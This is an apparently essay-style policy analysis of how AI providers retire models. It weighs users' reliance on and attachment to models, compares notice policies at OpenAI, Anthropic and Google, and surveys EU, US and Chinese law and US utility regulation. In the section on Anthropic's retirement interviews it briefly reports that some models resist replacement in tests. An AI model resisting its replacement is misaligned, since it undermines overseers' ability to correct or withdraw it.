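The point about governments is legally correct, but the appeal to warnings is weaker than it seems. DACA also came with warnings, since the memorandum that created it stated that it conferred no substantive right, and each grant lasted only two years. The Court considered these limits relevant to how much weight people's reliance deserved, but they did not excuse the department from considering that reliance. Similarly, users who know that a model will eventually be retired can still reasonably expect advance notice of the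 date.

How much a user may expect depends on what the provider has said about the model. OpenAI advises developers to build serious products on models other than "chat-latest", and so invites them to rely on those other models. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before retiring GPT-4o, which gave chat users reason to expect notice but not to expect that the model would stay. A provider can also be honest about how long users can rely on a model. Anthropic publishes a date for each active model before which it does not intend to retire it, and a developer who plans to use the model beyond that date has accepted a known risk.

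According to Wu's summary, the preprint *Deprecation as dispossession* (Luo and Chen Ying Claude, 2026) treats the end of a model as a form of dispossession that existing law and ethics fail to address. *The Deployment Problem*, a self-published essay, argues that the effort users put into a model gives them an interest that the law should protect. It compares removal without notice to constructive eviction, in which a landlord drives tenants out by making their home unusable.

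Users are like tenants in that both can put a great deal into something they don't own. But a lease gives tenants possession of a particular home for a period, while a ChatGPT subscriber has bought access to a service. Most of what subscribers personally put into it, such as prompts and saved conversations, can be kept after the model is gone. Their effort may have lost much of its value, which is a reason to give them warning and help but does not make the model theirs.

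The reliance argument therefore supports giving users notice of a replacement and reasons for it. It does not quite require consulting them, because a company can study how people use a model without asking them. If the company broke a specific promise, the argument also supports a remedy.

It is less clear how much notice would be enough. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice before retiring its models, and Kim found that developers made 89% of their moves away from those models after the shutdown date. OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants, and 13% of the moves came after shutdown. Kim concludes that longer notice prevents breakage, but the contrast depends heavily on the Assistants API. For five other OpenAI retirements with six to eight months' notice, between 59% and 97% of the moves still came late. Leaving the Assistants API also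 required developers to rewrite code, which may itself have made them plan ahead.

How a warning reaches people may matter as much as how early it comes. Several developers in Kim's data learned of a model's retirement from an error message. An email does not help if it goes to a contractor who set up the account and has since left, so Kim suggests that providers put the warning in the responses the program receives.

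### Can users simply leave?

Hirschman's distinction between exit and voice, which Lai used to interpret the #keep4o protest, comes from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). It suggests a third argument:

1. People who depend on a service need some way to protect themselves when it gets worse.
2. Customers usually do this by leaving, or by threatening to.
3. Attached users can't leave without losing the thing they want to keep.
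4. So they need an effective voice instead.

Hirschman was mostly explaining how customers behave, and he did not claim that companies owe every trapped customer a hearing. That moral claim is in the first premise, which one has to accept separately. But his work shows why competition may fail to protect those who stay. He began with the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though customers could use lorries instead. He thought this was because the customers who would have complained most effectively had switched to lorries. Something similar could happen with AI models. Wu points out that large organisations can protect themselves through contracts and technical resources. Once protected, they have little reason to campaign for individual subscribers.

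One objection to such a claim is that users can easily switch to a rival model, which is largely true for most developers. Kim found that only 8% of the moves to a named new model were to another provider, and that developers who reported a breakage were no more likely to leave than the rest. It is more likely that they found the old provider's successor good enough than that they were trapped, because most of these applications only sent prompts, which a rival's model could also have answered. Developers have to test any new model, so leaving may take little more work than staying. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first, which is a sensible precaution and evidence that they had a choice.

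The reply is much weaker when someone values the model itself. Cancelling a ChatGPT subscription punishes OpenAI but does not bring GPT-4o back, and no competitor can sell it. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) does describe users who "port" a companion to another platform, treating it as a set of traits that can run on any model. But *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) quotes a man who tried this and said he had got back "a xerox of a Xerox". Moving to another hosted service also offers no lasting protection, since that company will probably retire its models too.

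If these users need protection, the argument supports consulting them. But it doesn't require consultation, because a provider could protect them instead by making it easier to leave, for instance by letting them export their conversations and the companion's stored memories, or by releasing an old model's weights.

### What does a company owe people it encouraged to grow attached?

The last argument concerns the company's own part in creating the bond:

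1. A company that encourages people to become attached to a product, and profits from this, owes them care when it ends the attachment.
2. Some AI companies encourage attachment and profit from it.
3. So those companies owe their users care when they change or withdraw the product.

The second premise is easy to defend for companion apps. *Cruel Companionship* (Muldoon and Parke, 2025) describes the apps' human-like avatars and adjustable personalities. Replika advertised a "companion who cares" and charged $19.99 a month for a subscription that let users make it their partner or spouse. ChatGPT is a harder case. OpenAI sold GPT-4o as a general assistant, and its post about ChatGPT's safety on 26 August 2025 listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. But by then OpenAI knew that some subscribers were paying specifically to keep talking to GPT-4o.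 That gives it some responsibility for how it ended the arrangement, though less than a company that had set out to sell romance.

The kindest thing to do about a user's attachment to a model may be to end it. A participant in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) who was distressed when GPT-4o disappeared also named emotional dependence on ChatGPT as their biggest concern, adding, "I am not blind. I see that I am." Character.AI, a companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) considered the ban much needed, although they report in *"Death" of a Chatbot* that some of those affected called it "absolute hell". A user's distress at a change is therefore weak evidence that the company should not have made it.

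This objection also casts doubt on legacy access, the remedy many attached users want most. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on the end of AI relationships. They concluded that people who thought a loss was reversible got trapped trying to repair it, while those who ended the relationship themselves found more closure. One user, who kept loading old conversations into new chats, wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain".

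In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an option to go back reduced mourning, which seems to favour the opposite policy. Both findings could be true, since going back might spare people pain at first and prolong the attachment later, but neither study followed the same people over time. The contrast that Poonsiriwong and colleagues draw is also weaker than it sounds, because their own overview lists repeated attempts at repair as a common response in all seven patterns, including those in which users chose the ending.

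Care therefore requires more attention to how a company ends an attachment than to whether it does. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) lists what care would have required of Replika: telling users that the product fosters attachment, helping them through any change of personality, watching for dependence among vulnerable users, and limiting changes made without users' consent. A company could do the first three and still make a change to protect users. A strict consent rule could block such a change, because each user could veto it for their own companion, and the most dependent users might be the least likely to agree.

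This argument supports giving users notice, reasons and, as a remedy, help with the transition. Notice may help grieving users more than the funeral for the Claude 3 models suggests. Do and colleagues cite an experiment, by a different Kim and colleagues, in which people felt less loss when they knew beforehand that an immersive session with an AI was about to end. The effect was clearest among the most attached participants. Losing a companion of two years is much more serious than the end of a session, but the result is some evidence that notice isn't useless to grieving users.

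### The freedom to stop and the freedom to leave

A business may normally stop selling a product even if its customers depend on it. Robert Nozick defended this kind of freedom in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with the example of the conductor Arturo Toscanini, whose orchestra could not prosper without him. His retirement would have forced the musicians to look for other work, yet few people would think the musicians had a right to a say in his decision.

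OpenAI's case differs from the ageing conductor's because keeping GPT-4o running would not have restricted anyone's personal liberty. But it would have tied up chips and staff for the benefit of a small group, and a veto could have done so indefinitely. None of the four arguments justifies that or establishes a right to a vote. The affected-interests argument would give a say to too many other people, and the other three require only that the company take account of attached users, hear them or help them.

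A provider's freedom to stop offering a model is a much weaker objection to notice, reasons and consultation, because these leave the final decision with the provider. Toscanini could have retired whenever he liked and still told the orchestra in good time. These measures are not free, though. Kim argues that longer notice costs a provider little because so few developers leave, but doesn't count the expense of running the old model for the extra months. That expense could be large per person helped if hardly anyone uses the model.

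Users' freedom to leave also weakens any claim to control the decision, since a subscriber who dislikes the new model can stop paying. But people can use this freedom well only if they learn of a change in time to compare the alternatives and save their work. A company that defends its decision by saying users can leave therefore has a reason to give them notice. A silent update undermines that defence because users may not know the model has changed.

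## What do companies and the law promise users now?

Developers who rent a model through an API usually have a written promise of notice before it is replaced. People who use the same model in a chat app have a vaguer promise or none, and consumer law only partly makes up for this.

### Notice for developers

OpenAI promises developers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for image generators and specialised variants, such as models tuned for programming. OpenAI may withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. It may shorten any of the minimum periods because of safety or compliance concerns. Some developers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, arranged through OpenAI's sales team.

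Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring any publicly released model, and emails customers who are actively using the model on Anthropic's own API. It used to give much more than the minimum. Developers had six months to leave Claude 2 in 2025, and slightly longer for Claude Opus 3. Every retirement Anthropic has announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice.

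Google promises two weeks' notice before it withdraws a preview model or changes the model behind a "latest" alias. It states no minimum notice for its stable Gemini models, saying only that they "usually don't change". On 8 October 2026 Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash, a stable model that was eight weeks old, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes first mentioned the change that day.

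On 18 September, Google told users of its older Gemini 2.5 models that the models were not deprecated and would keep running "until further notice". Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, shows that on 2 November Google said it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 1 December. Developers would have to change some of their code as well as the model's name. On 1 December, Google also gave two weeks' notice that it would replace Gemini 4 Argon, which it had called its most capable model when it released it on 13 October. Argon's successor costs the same per unit of text but can use more text on reasoning, so each answer may cost more.

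A program that requests a retired Claude model gets an error, whereas Google has been answering requests for its own retired models with another model. Google's method keeps more applications running but makes the change easier to miss. A developer whose prompts depended on the old model may first learn of the change from a customer.

Much longer notice is commercially possible. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, sets a model's retirement date 18 months after launch and makes that date available at launch. It reserves the right to retire a model with less notice if it has compliance or security problems.

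### Notice for chat users

When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it told users that "we'll always be clear about what's changing and when". An announcement on the day of a removal would keep that promise. On its help page about the GPT-4o removal, OpenAI promised advance notice of future removals from the API, but not from ChatGPT.

Anthropic's published retirement dates apply to its developer platforms, not to the Claude app. In the 2022 version of its *Terms of Service*, Google made consumers a firmer promise of "reasonable advance notice" if it stopped offering a service or made a material change that harmed people's use of it. The exceptions were urgent situations, such as preventing abuse or fixing a security problem. Google also promised a chance to export content. But "reasonable" does not specify how much notice, and Google could argue that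 replacing one Gemini model with a better one harms nobody's use of the service.

| Provider and users | Minimum notice | Stated exception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, API, generally available models | 6 months | Safety or compliance |
| OpenAI, API, specialised and image models | 3 months | Safety or compliance |
| Anthropic, API | 60 days | None |
| Google, Gemini API, stable models | None stated | Not applicable |
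| Google, Gemini API, preview models | 2 weeks | None |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | No period, only clarity about what changes and when | None |
| Google, consumer services (2022 terms) | "Reasonable" | Urgent situations |

### Are these promises binding?

OpenAI publishes its notice periods on a documentation page that it can edit, and in 2026 it shortened the period for image generators. In July, the page did not yet list them among the models that get only three months' notice, and the image models whose retirement OpenAI had announced in June got six months. By November, the list included image generators, and gpt-image-2, released in April, got three months. OpenAI had also removed a sentence promising "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance required a faster retirement.

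OpenAI has also departed from the policy without changing it. In October 2026, it gave three months' notice instead of six for GPT-4o's last snapshots, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Two weeks earlier it had given the full six months for GPT-5.1, so it had evidently not abandoned the rule. On OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the company was shutting down the models given three months "without required notice".

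The customer's contract determines whether the notice was legally "required". A documentation page is not a contract, but a contract can incorporate one. A large customer can insist on this, though an individual developer who accepts the standard terms usually can't. The same is true of Anthropic's 60-day notice period, which is also in its developer documentation. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) are a contract with each person who uses the Claude app, so a notice period in those terms would have more legal force.

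Google Cloud comes closest to a binding promise. Its *Generative AI on Vertex AI deprecations* refers customers to the company's terms of service, under which a deprecated service stays available for at least a set period. Google kept one software module running for exactly a year after deprecating it. However, the policy covers only services listed in the terms, and it is unclear whether a single version of Gemini counts as one. Google Cloud promises much less for models. It announces a retirement date once the next stable version is out and blocks new access a month before that date.

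### Anthropic's preserved weights and Claude Opus 3

In November 2025 Anthropic made an unusual set of promises about retired models, including one to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. Keeping the weights doesn't in itself give users access to a retired model.

Anthropic says it has to retire models because the cost and complexity of offering them grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. This is plausible, since even a little-used model takes up chips, but Anthropic gave no figures. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much keeping one more old model would cost, or whether its remaining users would pay enough to cover it.

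Anthropic also promised to interview each model when retiring it. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences it expresses about future models, and keep the transcript with a written report. The company did not commit to acting on those preferences. Its reasons for the process include the speculative possibility that models have interests that matter morally and the tendency of some models to resist replacement in tests.

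Users have no formal role in any of this, and Anthropic promises them no interview, survey or comment period. In the trial run with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the model's answers included a request for more support for users who had come to value a retiring model, and Anthropic published a support page in response. A company that asks a model about its preferences before retiring it could also ask the model's users, whose interests are much less speculative.

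Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of the Claude app. Developers can apply for API access, and *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant it liberally. In its interview, the model expressed interest in sharing its reflections, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter. Staff planned to post one of its essays each week for at least three months, reviewing but not editing them.

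Anthropic gives ordinary subscribers legacy access to Opus 3, whereas OpenAI had ended such access to GPT-4o by mid-February. Anthropic chose Opus 3 partly because many users loved it and partly because its own staff and outside researchers found it interesting. It has not committed to doing the same for other models, and it has published no procedure for users to request it.

### A European consumer's right to leave

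European Union law gives consumers a right that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. Article 19 of Directive 2019/770, which covers digital content and services, applies when a trader supplies a service over time and changes it by more than it needs to in order to keep the service in line with the contract and the law. A security fix would normally fall outside the article. For other changes, it works like this:

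1. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it. The trader must make the change at no extra cost to the consumer, and must explain it clearly.
2. If the change harms the consumer's access to the service or use of it, and the harm is more than minor, the trader must also give notice reasonably in advance. The notice must describe the change, say when it will happen and mention the right to leave. It must come on a durable medium, such as an email, that the consumer can keep.
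3. The consumer may then end the contract free of charge. They have 30 days from the notice or from the change itself, whichever is later.
4. The right to leave disappears if the trader lets the consumer keep the unmodified service at no extra cost and that version still meets the trader's legal obligations. The notice must then mention this option instead.

Suppose a man in Lyon has paid a year in advance for a chatbot he uses to practise Italian, and the provider replaces the model with one that keeps switching to French. The provider can do this only if the contract allows such changes for a stated reason. Important operational reasons count under the directive's recitals, which explain its aims, and a shortage of chips might well be one. Because the change makes the chatbot much worse for practising Italian, the provider must warn him beforehand. The warning must be on a durable medium,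 and a blog post probably doesn't qualify. In *Content Services* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held, under an earlier consumer directive, that a link to an ordinary web page was not a durable medium. If he leaves, he gets back the money for the unused months.

His case would be harder if the new model were better at Italian but had a different personality. The recitals require an objective test of how far a change harms consumers, based on the service's nature and purpose and on what is normal for services of that type. A court might accept that personality is a main feature of a companion app, but the provider of a general assistant could argue that most people would consider the change an improvement. The man's own attachment would count for little, so the test gives the least protection to the users who lose the most.

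After OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users in August 2025, it could have used the exception for an unmodified version to argue that they no longer had a right to cancel under Article 19, since they could keep the old model for the same price. People with free accounts could keep it only by buying a subscription. The directive can protect them too, because it covers many services that people get in exchange for personal data, but the right to cancel a free account is of little use to them.

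Article 19 requires the trader to explain clearly any change that goes beyond what is needed to keep the service in conformity, even if the change harms nobody. It gives consumers notice and a remedy, but not a veto. The contract must contain a valid reason for such changes, but the trader doesn't have to justify a particular decision in detail, consult anyone or keep the old model.

The right to leave is also less useful to people who pay monthly, because they could cancel at the end of the month anyway. Only consumers have this right. The freelance translator who drafts contracts with GPT-5.6 uses the model for work, so she doesn't have it unless national law extends it to her.

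Article 19 covers changes to a service, not a trader's decision to end the whole contract. National contract law and the EU's older rules on unfair terms govern that decision. Under those rules, a term may be unfair if it lets a trader end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice when it has no serious grounds.

The European Commission has been preparing a further law, the Digital Fairness Act, aimed at problems such as manipulative design, addictive features and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. It held a public consultation from July to October 2025 and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. A proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt it, which usually takes a year or more, so for now users have to rely on Article 19.

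### The position in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of Article 19. A subscriber's protection depends first on the contract, and providers write their contracts to leave themselves free to change the service. In its terms of use of December 2024, OpenAI promised advance notice and a refund of unused prepaid fees if it discontinued its services. That promise would probably not cover the removal of one model from ChatGPT, because the service itself would continue.

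Under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, a court may enforce a promise that a company made outside the contract if the company should have expected people to rely on it, they did, and only enforcement would avoid injustice. This is close to the moral argument from reliance. OpenAI's six-month minimum for developers is a good candidate because it is specific and OpenAI says it is meant to give customers time to plan. Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o is a poor candidate because a court would have to decide how much is plenty. A developer would also have to deal with any contract terms on changes to the service and limits on liability.

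Consumer protection law can also help users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, meaning claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A company would run a real risk of FTC action if it sold annual subscriptions by advertising a particular model that it had already decided to remove within weeks. Quietly replacing a model while still advertising the old one might also be deceptive. Retiring a model probably wouldn't be deceptive if the company announced it honestly and had said when selling the service that it would change.

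The FTC can also act against a practice as unfair, but only if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that outweighs the practice's benefits to consumers or competition. The commission's 1980 policy statement says that emotional harm will not ordinarily be enough, so most users who grieve for a replaced model have no case. A business whose product breaks when a model is replaced has a clearer injury, but it also has a better chance of avoiding that injury by testing the successor before the switch.

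Individuals can't sue under the FTC Act. Most states have similar consumer laws that allow private suits, but a user who lost one model from a $20 subscription would struggle to prove much financial loss. OpenAI's terms also require individual arbitration for most disputes, which makes it hard for users to combine small claims.

Companion apps face more specific rules in some states. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI when they might reasonably think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. But the law doesn't require operators to warn users before changing or ending a companion.

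### China's rules for companion services

China does have a rule about ending such services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued in April 2026, took effect on 15 July. They cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that work assistants, customer service and question answering fall outside the rules if they don't involve such interaction. The firm also thinks the Measures probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

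A companion app clearly meets the definition. A general assistant that some people treat as a friend is a borderline case, because the definition depends on the service the provider offers and doesn't mention how users feel about it.

In the law firm City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, Article 20 requires a provider to tell users before it stops offering the service, or to publish a notice promptly if it can't tell them in advance. It sets no minimum notice period and doesn't require the provider to give reasons or consult anyone. It applies only when the service stops, so a provider could replace the model behind a companion, and with it much of the companion's personality, without triggering Article 20.

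Such a change might instead trigger Article 22, which requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment when new technology significantly changes the service, and to send the report to the provincial internet regulator. Users don't take part, but the assessment has to cover how the provider has handled their complaints. Under Article 21, the provider must offer an easy way to complain, set deadlines for replies and tell people the result. So users' objections can reach the regulator, but only through a report the provider writes.

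Article 16 of the Measures also makes it easier to leave a service by giving users the option to copy or delete their chat history. Someone could use the copy to try to recreate a companion on another service.

Article 24 of the Chinese rule requires a provider that discovers a major safety risk in its service to take measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service, and to keep records. Together with the second half of Article 20, this lets the provider stop a dangerous service at once and publish a notice promptly afterwards. The notice doesn't have to explain what went wrong, so users may be unable to judge whether there was really an emergency. OpenAI's policy for developers allows it to shorten notice for safety reasons, whereas the Chinese rule requires a provider to intervene.

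The fines are small for a large company. If no other law sets a penalty, a provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or up to 200,000 if the violation harms someone's life or health. The authorities can also order it to stop providing the service, which is a much bigger threat. In *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (Legal Affairs Reference, 2026), Xin Yanyan, who works at a centre for AI governance, described the accountability system as centred on administrative regulation. Officials enforce the rules, and the Measures give users no part in a provider's decision.

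In the month the Measures took effect, the Chinese companies ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew the agents, or customised chatbots, from their respective chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. If Article 20 covered those agents, their users were entitled to a warning, or to a prompt notice if a warning was impossible. The Measures gave users no right to keep the agents or to object before their withdrawal.

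## What does utility regulation show?

In the United States, most electricity companies need a public body's approval to raise their prices, and telephone carriers and gas pipelines need permission to stop a service. Customers can object before the decision, so they already have a form of standing. These procedures have been used for a long time and provide some evidence of what a hearing achieves.

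### How a rate case works

A state's public utility commission sets the prices of most privately owned electricity companies in a rate case, which resembles a trial.

1. Filing: the company asks for new prices and submits its accounts and its experts' testimony.
2. Notice: customers learn, often from a leaflet with the bill, what they would pay and how to comment.
3. Intervention: groups with a stake in the outcome ask to become parties, known as intervenors. Anyone else can still comment.
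4. Evidence: intervenors and the commission's staff examine the accounts, demand further documents and file testimony in reply.
5. Hearing: the parties question each other's witnesses before the commissioners or a judge, unless they have settled.
6. Decision: the commissioners vote, and must justify the result from the evidence.
7. Appeal: a party that loses can go to court.

A full case usually takes nine months to a year. Illinois law, for example, gives the commission there about eleven months.

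The commission's main task is to work out the revenue requirement, the total that the company may collect from customers in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

The rate base is the money the company has invested in power stations, wires and other equipment, less depreciation, counting only what the commission thinks it spent prudently. The allowed return is the percentage that investors may earn on the rate base. Once the commissioners have a total, they decide how much of it households, shops and factories will each pay.

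Customers can contest every term in the formula, as well as the division. *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy* (Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller, 2013) describes a 2006 case in which the Illinois electricity company Commonwealth Edison wanted $337 million more a year and an 11% return on shareholders' money. The Citizens Utility Board, which represents customers in the state, hired an expert who argued for a much lower return. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below the 10.19% that its own staff had recommended. The board also challenged many of the company's expenses and won on some.

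No AI provider has to open its accounts like this. OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that 0.1% of users chose it each day, but nobody outside the company could demand to see the records behind that figure or to know what it cost to serve those users, as an intervenor in a rate case could have.

### Who speaks for customers?

Few households could fight a rate case themselves, because the evidence is long and technical and the saving on one bill is small. Since the early 1970s, 33 states have therefore created publicly funded consumer advocates. These offices are independent of the commission, receive everything the company files, and can call witnesses and appeal. Fremeth and colleagues put the average office's budget at $1–2 million in 2009, with 10 to 15 staff. Advocates now also do much of their work outside rate cases, in the working groups, public meetings and legislative hearings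 that Katz and Schneider (2023) describe.

Private groups intervene too, including associations of retired people and of industrial power users. California requires utilities to pay some of them. To be paid, a group must show that it represents customers, that taking part unpaid would cause it significant financial hardship, and that it contributed substantially to the decision. The utility recovers the money through its prices, so customers fund their own representation.

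*Decision Granting Compensation to The Utility Reform Network* (2025), a judge's draft for the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), shows how closely the state examines claims for compensation. The Utility Reform Network (TURN), a customers' group, asked for $295,598 for its work on a dispute over landlines. The judge proposed $270,859 after reviewing TURN's contributions one by one, so a group that had only expressed anger would have struggled to get anything.

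### Do advocates change the outcome?

Fremeth and colleagues examined 1,349 rate cases involving 186 electricity companies from 1980 to 2007. In states with an advocate, commissions allowed shareholders a return that was 0.45 percentage points lower on average. For a typical company with $1.75 billion of shareholders' money invested, the difference was $7.9 million a year, or 3.7% of its operating income. A household saved about $6 a year.

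Companies also seemed to avoid rate cases when there was an advocate. An advocate's presence lowered the chance of a rate case in any given year by 14 percentage points, against an overall average of 28%. The study attributes this to companies controlling their costs more tightly and delaying requests they expected to go badly.

Advocates had their largest effect on how commissions divided the bill between households and businesses. Households in states with advocates paid less relative to businesses, which saved a typical household $42 a year. On these figures, most of the households' gain came from other customers and only a little from the company. An advocate for attached users might likewise win them cheap access to an old model at the expense of other subscribers.

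The $42 estimate is fragile, though. The method compares each state with itself before and after it created an advocate, and only California, Tennessee and Wyoming created one in the years for which the researchers had data on household and business prices. The estimate for returns is better supported, because sixteen states created an advocate after 1980.

Both estimates could still reflect a change in politics. Holburn and Bergh (2006) found in *Consumer capture of regulatory institutions* that a state's political conditions influenced the creation of advocates more than rising fuel costs did. A legislature that had turned against the electricity companies might have created an advocate and also pressed the commission to be stricter. Fremeth and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the presence of a state ombudsman, who handles complaints about government, to predict which states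 would have an advocate. The estimated effect on returns rose to 0.83 points. But they suggest that states with ombudsmen may favour consumers more in general, in which case their commissions might have been stricter even without an advocate.

Even so, a small expert office that can see the company's figures probably shifts decisions a little, despite having no vote.

### Permission to stop a service

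Retiring a model is more like closing a telephone service than raising a price. Section 214 of the Communications Act of 1934 forbids a carrier to "discontinue, reduce, or impair" a service without approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A similar rule for AI would cover some unannounced updates as well as retirements, since cutting the time a model spends on a problem could impair the service.

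The test is whether the change would harm the "public convenience and necessity", now or in future. The FCC normally approves the change unless customers would be left without the service or a reasonable substitute, or the public would be harmed in some other way. It has traditionally weighed the carrier's cost of continuing against the need for the service, and considered how good the alternatives are and how much more they cost.

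The timetable is short:

1. The carrier tells its customers no later than the day it applies.
2. FCC staff check the application and publish a notice.
3. Anyone may comment. FCC's *Comments Invited on AT&T’s Section 214 Application* (2026), published on 13 July, gave people until 28 July.
4. On the 31st day after the notice, approval is automatic unless staff have pulled the application out for closer review.

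FCC staff rarely remove a carrier's application to discontinue a service from automatic approval. According to the FCC's summary of its latest rules in the Federal Register (2026), they removed only 11 applications in five years, nine of them because of a government shutdown, and approved all 11. Customers can object, but their objections almost never stop a carrier from ending a service. However, carriers may have filed only the easy cases. The FCC adopted a demanding test of replacement services in 2016, and nearly eight years passed before anyone applied under it. The agency blames confusion about the test, but the test may also have deterred carriers whose replacements were poor.

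The FCC has made it even easier for carriers to end services. In March 2025, its staff let carriers stop offering old voice services and slower data services to new customers without applying first. In May, they extended this to internet calling over copper wires. In March 2026, the commissioners made these changes permanent and replaced two tests of substitutes with a single list. Under the new rules, a carrier qualifies for fast approval if any of five kinds of replacement is available throughout the area, including mobile service and internet calling over a provider's own network. The 31-day clock applies to every carrier, including dominant ones, which used to wait 60 days. When the FCC published the rules in April, it delayed several sections from taking effect, including the one on applications.

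Grandfathering a service means closing it to new customers while existing customers keep it, which closely resembles legacy access. The carrier must tell existing customers what alternatives they have and the earliest date on which it intends to seek permission to end the service. Anthropic's published retirement dates give developers similar notice, though Anthropic doesn't need anyone's permission to retire a model.

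Alarm makers were in much the same position as developers who have built a product on one model. Some of their equipment worked only over old lines, so they asked the FCC to require that replacements carry the equipment's signals. The FCC refused, pointing out that its 2016 rules had protected such devices only until 2025, which gave the makers almost ten years to adapt. This is a sensible way to treat commercial reliance if the warning is long enough, though ten years is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

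Gas customers have stronger protection on paper. Section 7(b) of the Natural Gas Act bars a company from abandoning an interstate pipeline or service until the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has held a hearing. FERC must find either that the gas supply is too depleted to justify continuing or that the public convenience or necessity permits the closure. The Act sets no deadline. For some smaller closures, FERC publishes a notice and the company may go ahead if nobody protests within 60 days, but an unresolved protest turns the request into a full application.

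The Supreme Court has read the duty strictly. In *United Gas Pipe Line Co. v. McCombs* (1979), producers had stopped deliveries from a Texas tract when the known reserves ran out. Drillers later found more gas there, and the Court held that the producers still owed it to the original buyer because nobody had obtained permission to abandon the service.

### AT&T and California's landlines

The dispute TURN worked on shows what happens when regulators disagree about what counts as a substitute. California requires at least one company in every area, called the carrier of last resort, to provide basic telephone service to anyone who asks. In March 2023, AT&T asked to give up this role across much of the state.

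TURN and a disability group protested within five weeks that the application was too vague for customers to tell whether it affected them. The judge made AT&T refile it with more detail, and later ordered better notices to customers, local governments and tribes. TURN helped edit the drafts. According to the CPUC (2024), more than 5,800 people attended the eight public forums the state held in early 2024. On 20 June 2024, more than fifteen months after AT&T applied, the commission dismissed the request. Johnson (2024), of the state's consumer advocate, wrote that approval would have left about 29.5 million Californians, including over 500,000 landline customers, without guaranteed service.

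Most of the public comments opposed AT&T, but the commission didn't decide by counting them. AT&T had to show that another company would take over the duty, and when the judge asked other carriers, none volunteered. The comments still mattered as evidence. When the commission questioned whether mobile service was an adequate replacement, it quoted people who described where mobile phones didn't work. Wu thinks users have this kind of local knowledge about AI models.

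AT&T then asked the FCC for permission to end its old voice service at 360 exchanges in California, which served about 199,000 customers according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Extends Public Input Period on AT&T's Petitions* (2026). It promised that all of them could have its replacement, AT&T Phone-Advanced. It also reported more than 4,000 outages in the state from copper theft in 2025, so the old service would not have been reliable even if it had been kept. The FCC approved the request on 29 June 2026, but California's stricter rules still prevented the change until 20 November, when the FCC partly overrode them (Neenan, *FCC Preempts California Copper Retirement Rules*, 2026). California had sued the FCC in June over its claim to have the power to override state rules, and is considering another challenge.

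The FCC's case for mobile service relies on national figures, such as 4G coverage at 99% of locations. California relied partly on people who came to a hearing because they had a problem. Both could be right, since national coverage can be high while someone in a valley has no signal. Similarly, when a provider replaces a model, the new one may score better on general tests but do worse at one customer's work.

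The process was quick in 18 other states, where AT&T applied on 1 December 2025 to end service for about 90,000 customers and received automatic approval on 12 January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AT&T Approved to Discontinue Service at More Than 30% of Copper Footprint* (2026). A six-week delay would be tolerable for most model retirements, but fifteen months is longer than many models last.

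### Who pays to keep an old model running?

In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026), the FCC chairman said that one provider reported spending about $6 billion a year on copper lines for a shrinking number of customers. Old AI models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Anthropic says its costs grow roughly in line with the number of models it serves, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published the cost of serving one old model, so the numbers below are invented.

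Suppose a provider spends $60,000 a month to keep an old model available, for reserved chips, safety monitoring and support, however few people use it. Each user's requests cost another $4 a month. If the remaining users pay the whole cost, each one owes:

monthly charge = ($60,000 ÷ number of users) + $4

Now suppose the provider caps the charge at $10 and spreads any shortfall over two million other subscribers.

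| Remaining users | Full charge per user | Shortfall with a $10 cap | Cost to each other subscriber |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $7 | None | None |
| 10,000 | $10 | None | None |
| 5,000 | $16 | $30,000 | 1.5 cents |
| 1,000 | $64 | $54,000 | 2.7 cents |
| 200 | $304 | $58,800 | 2.9 cents |

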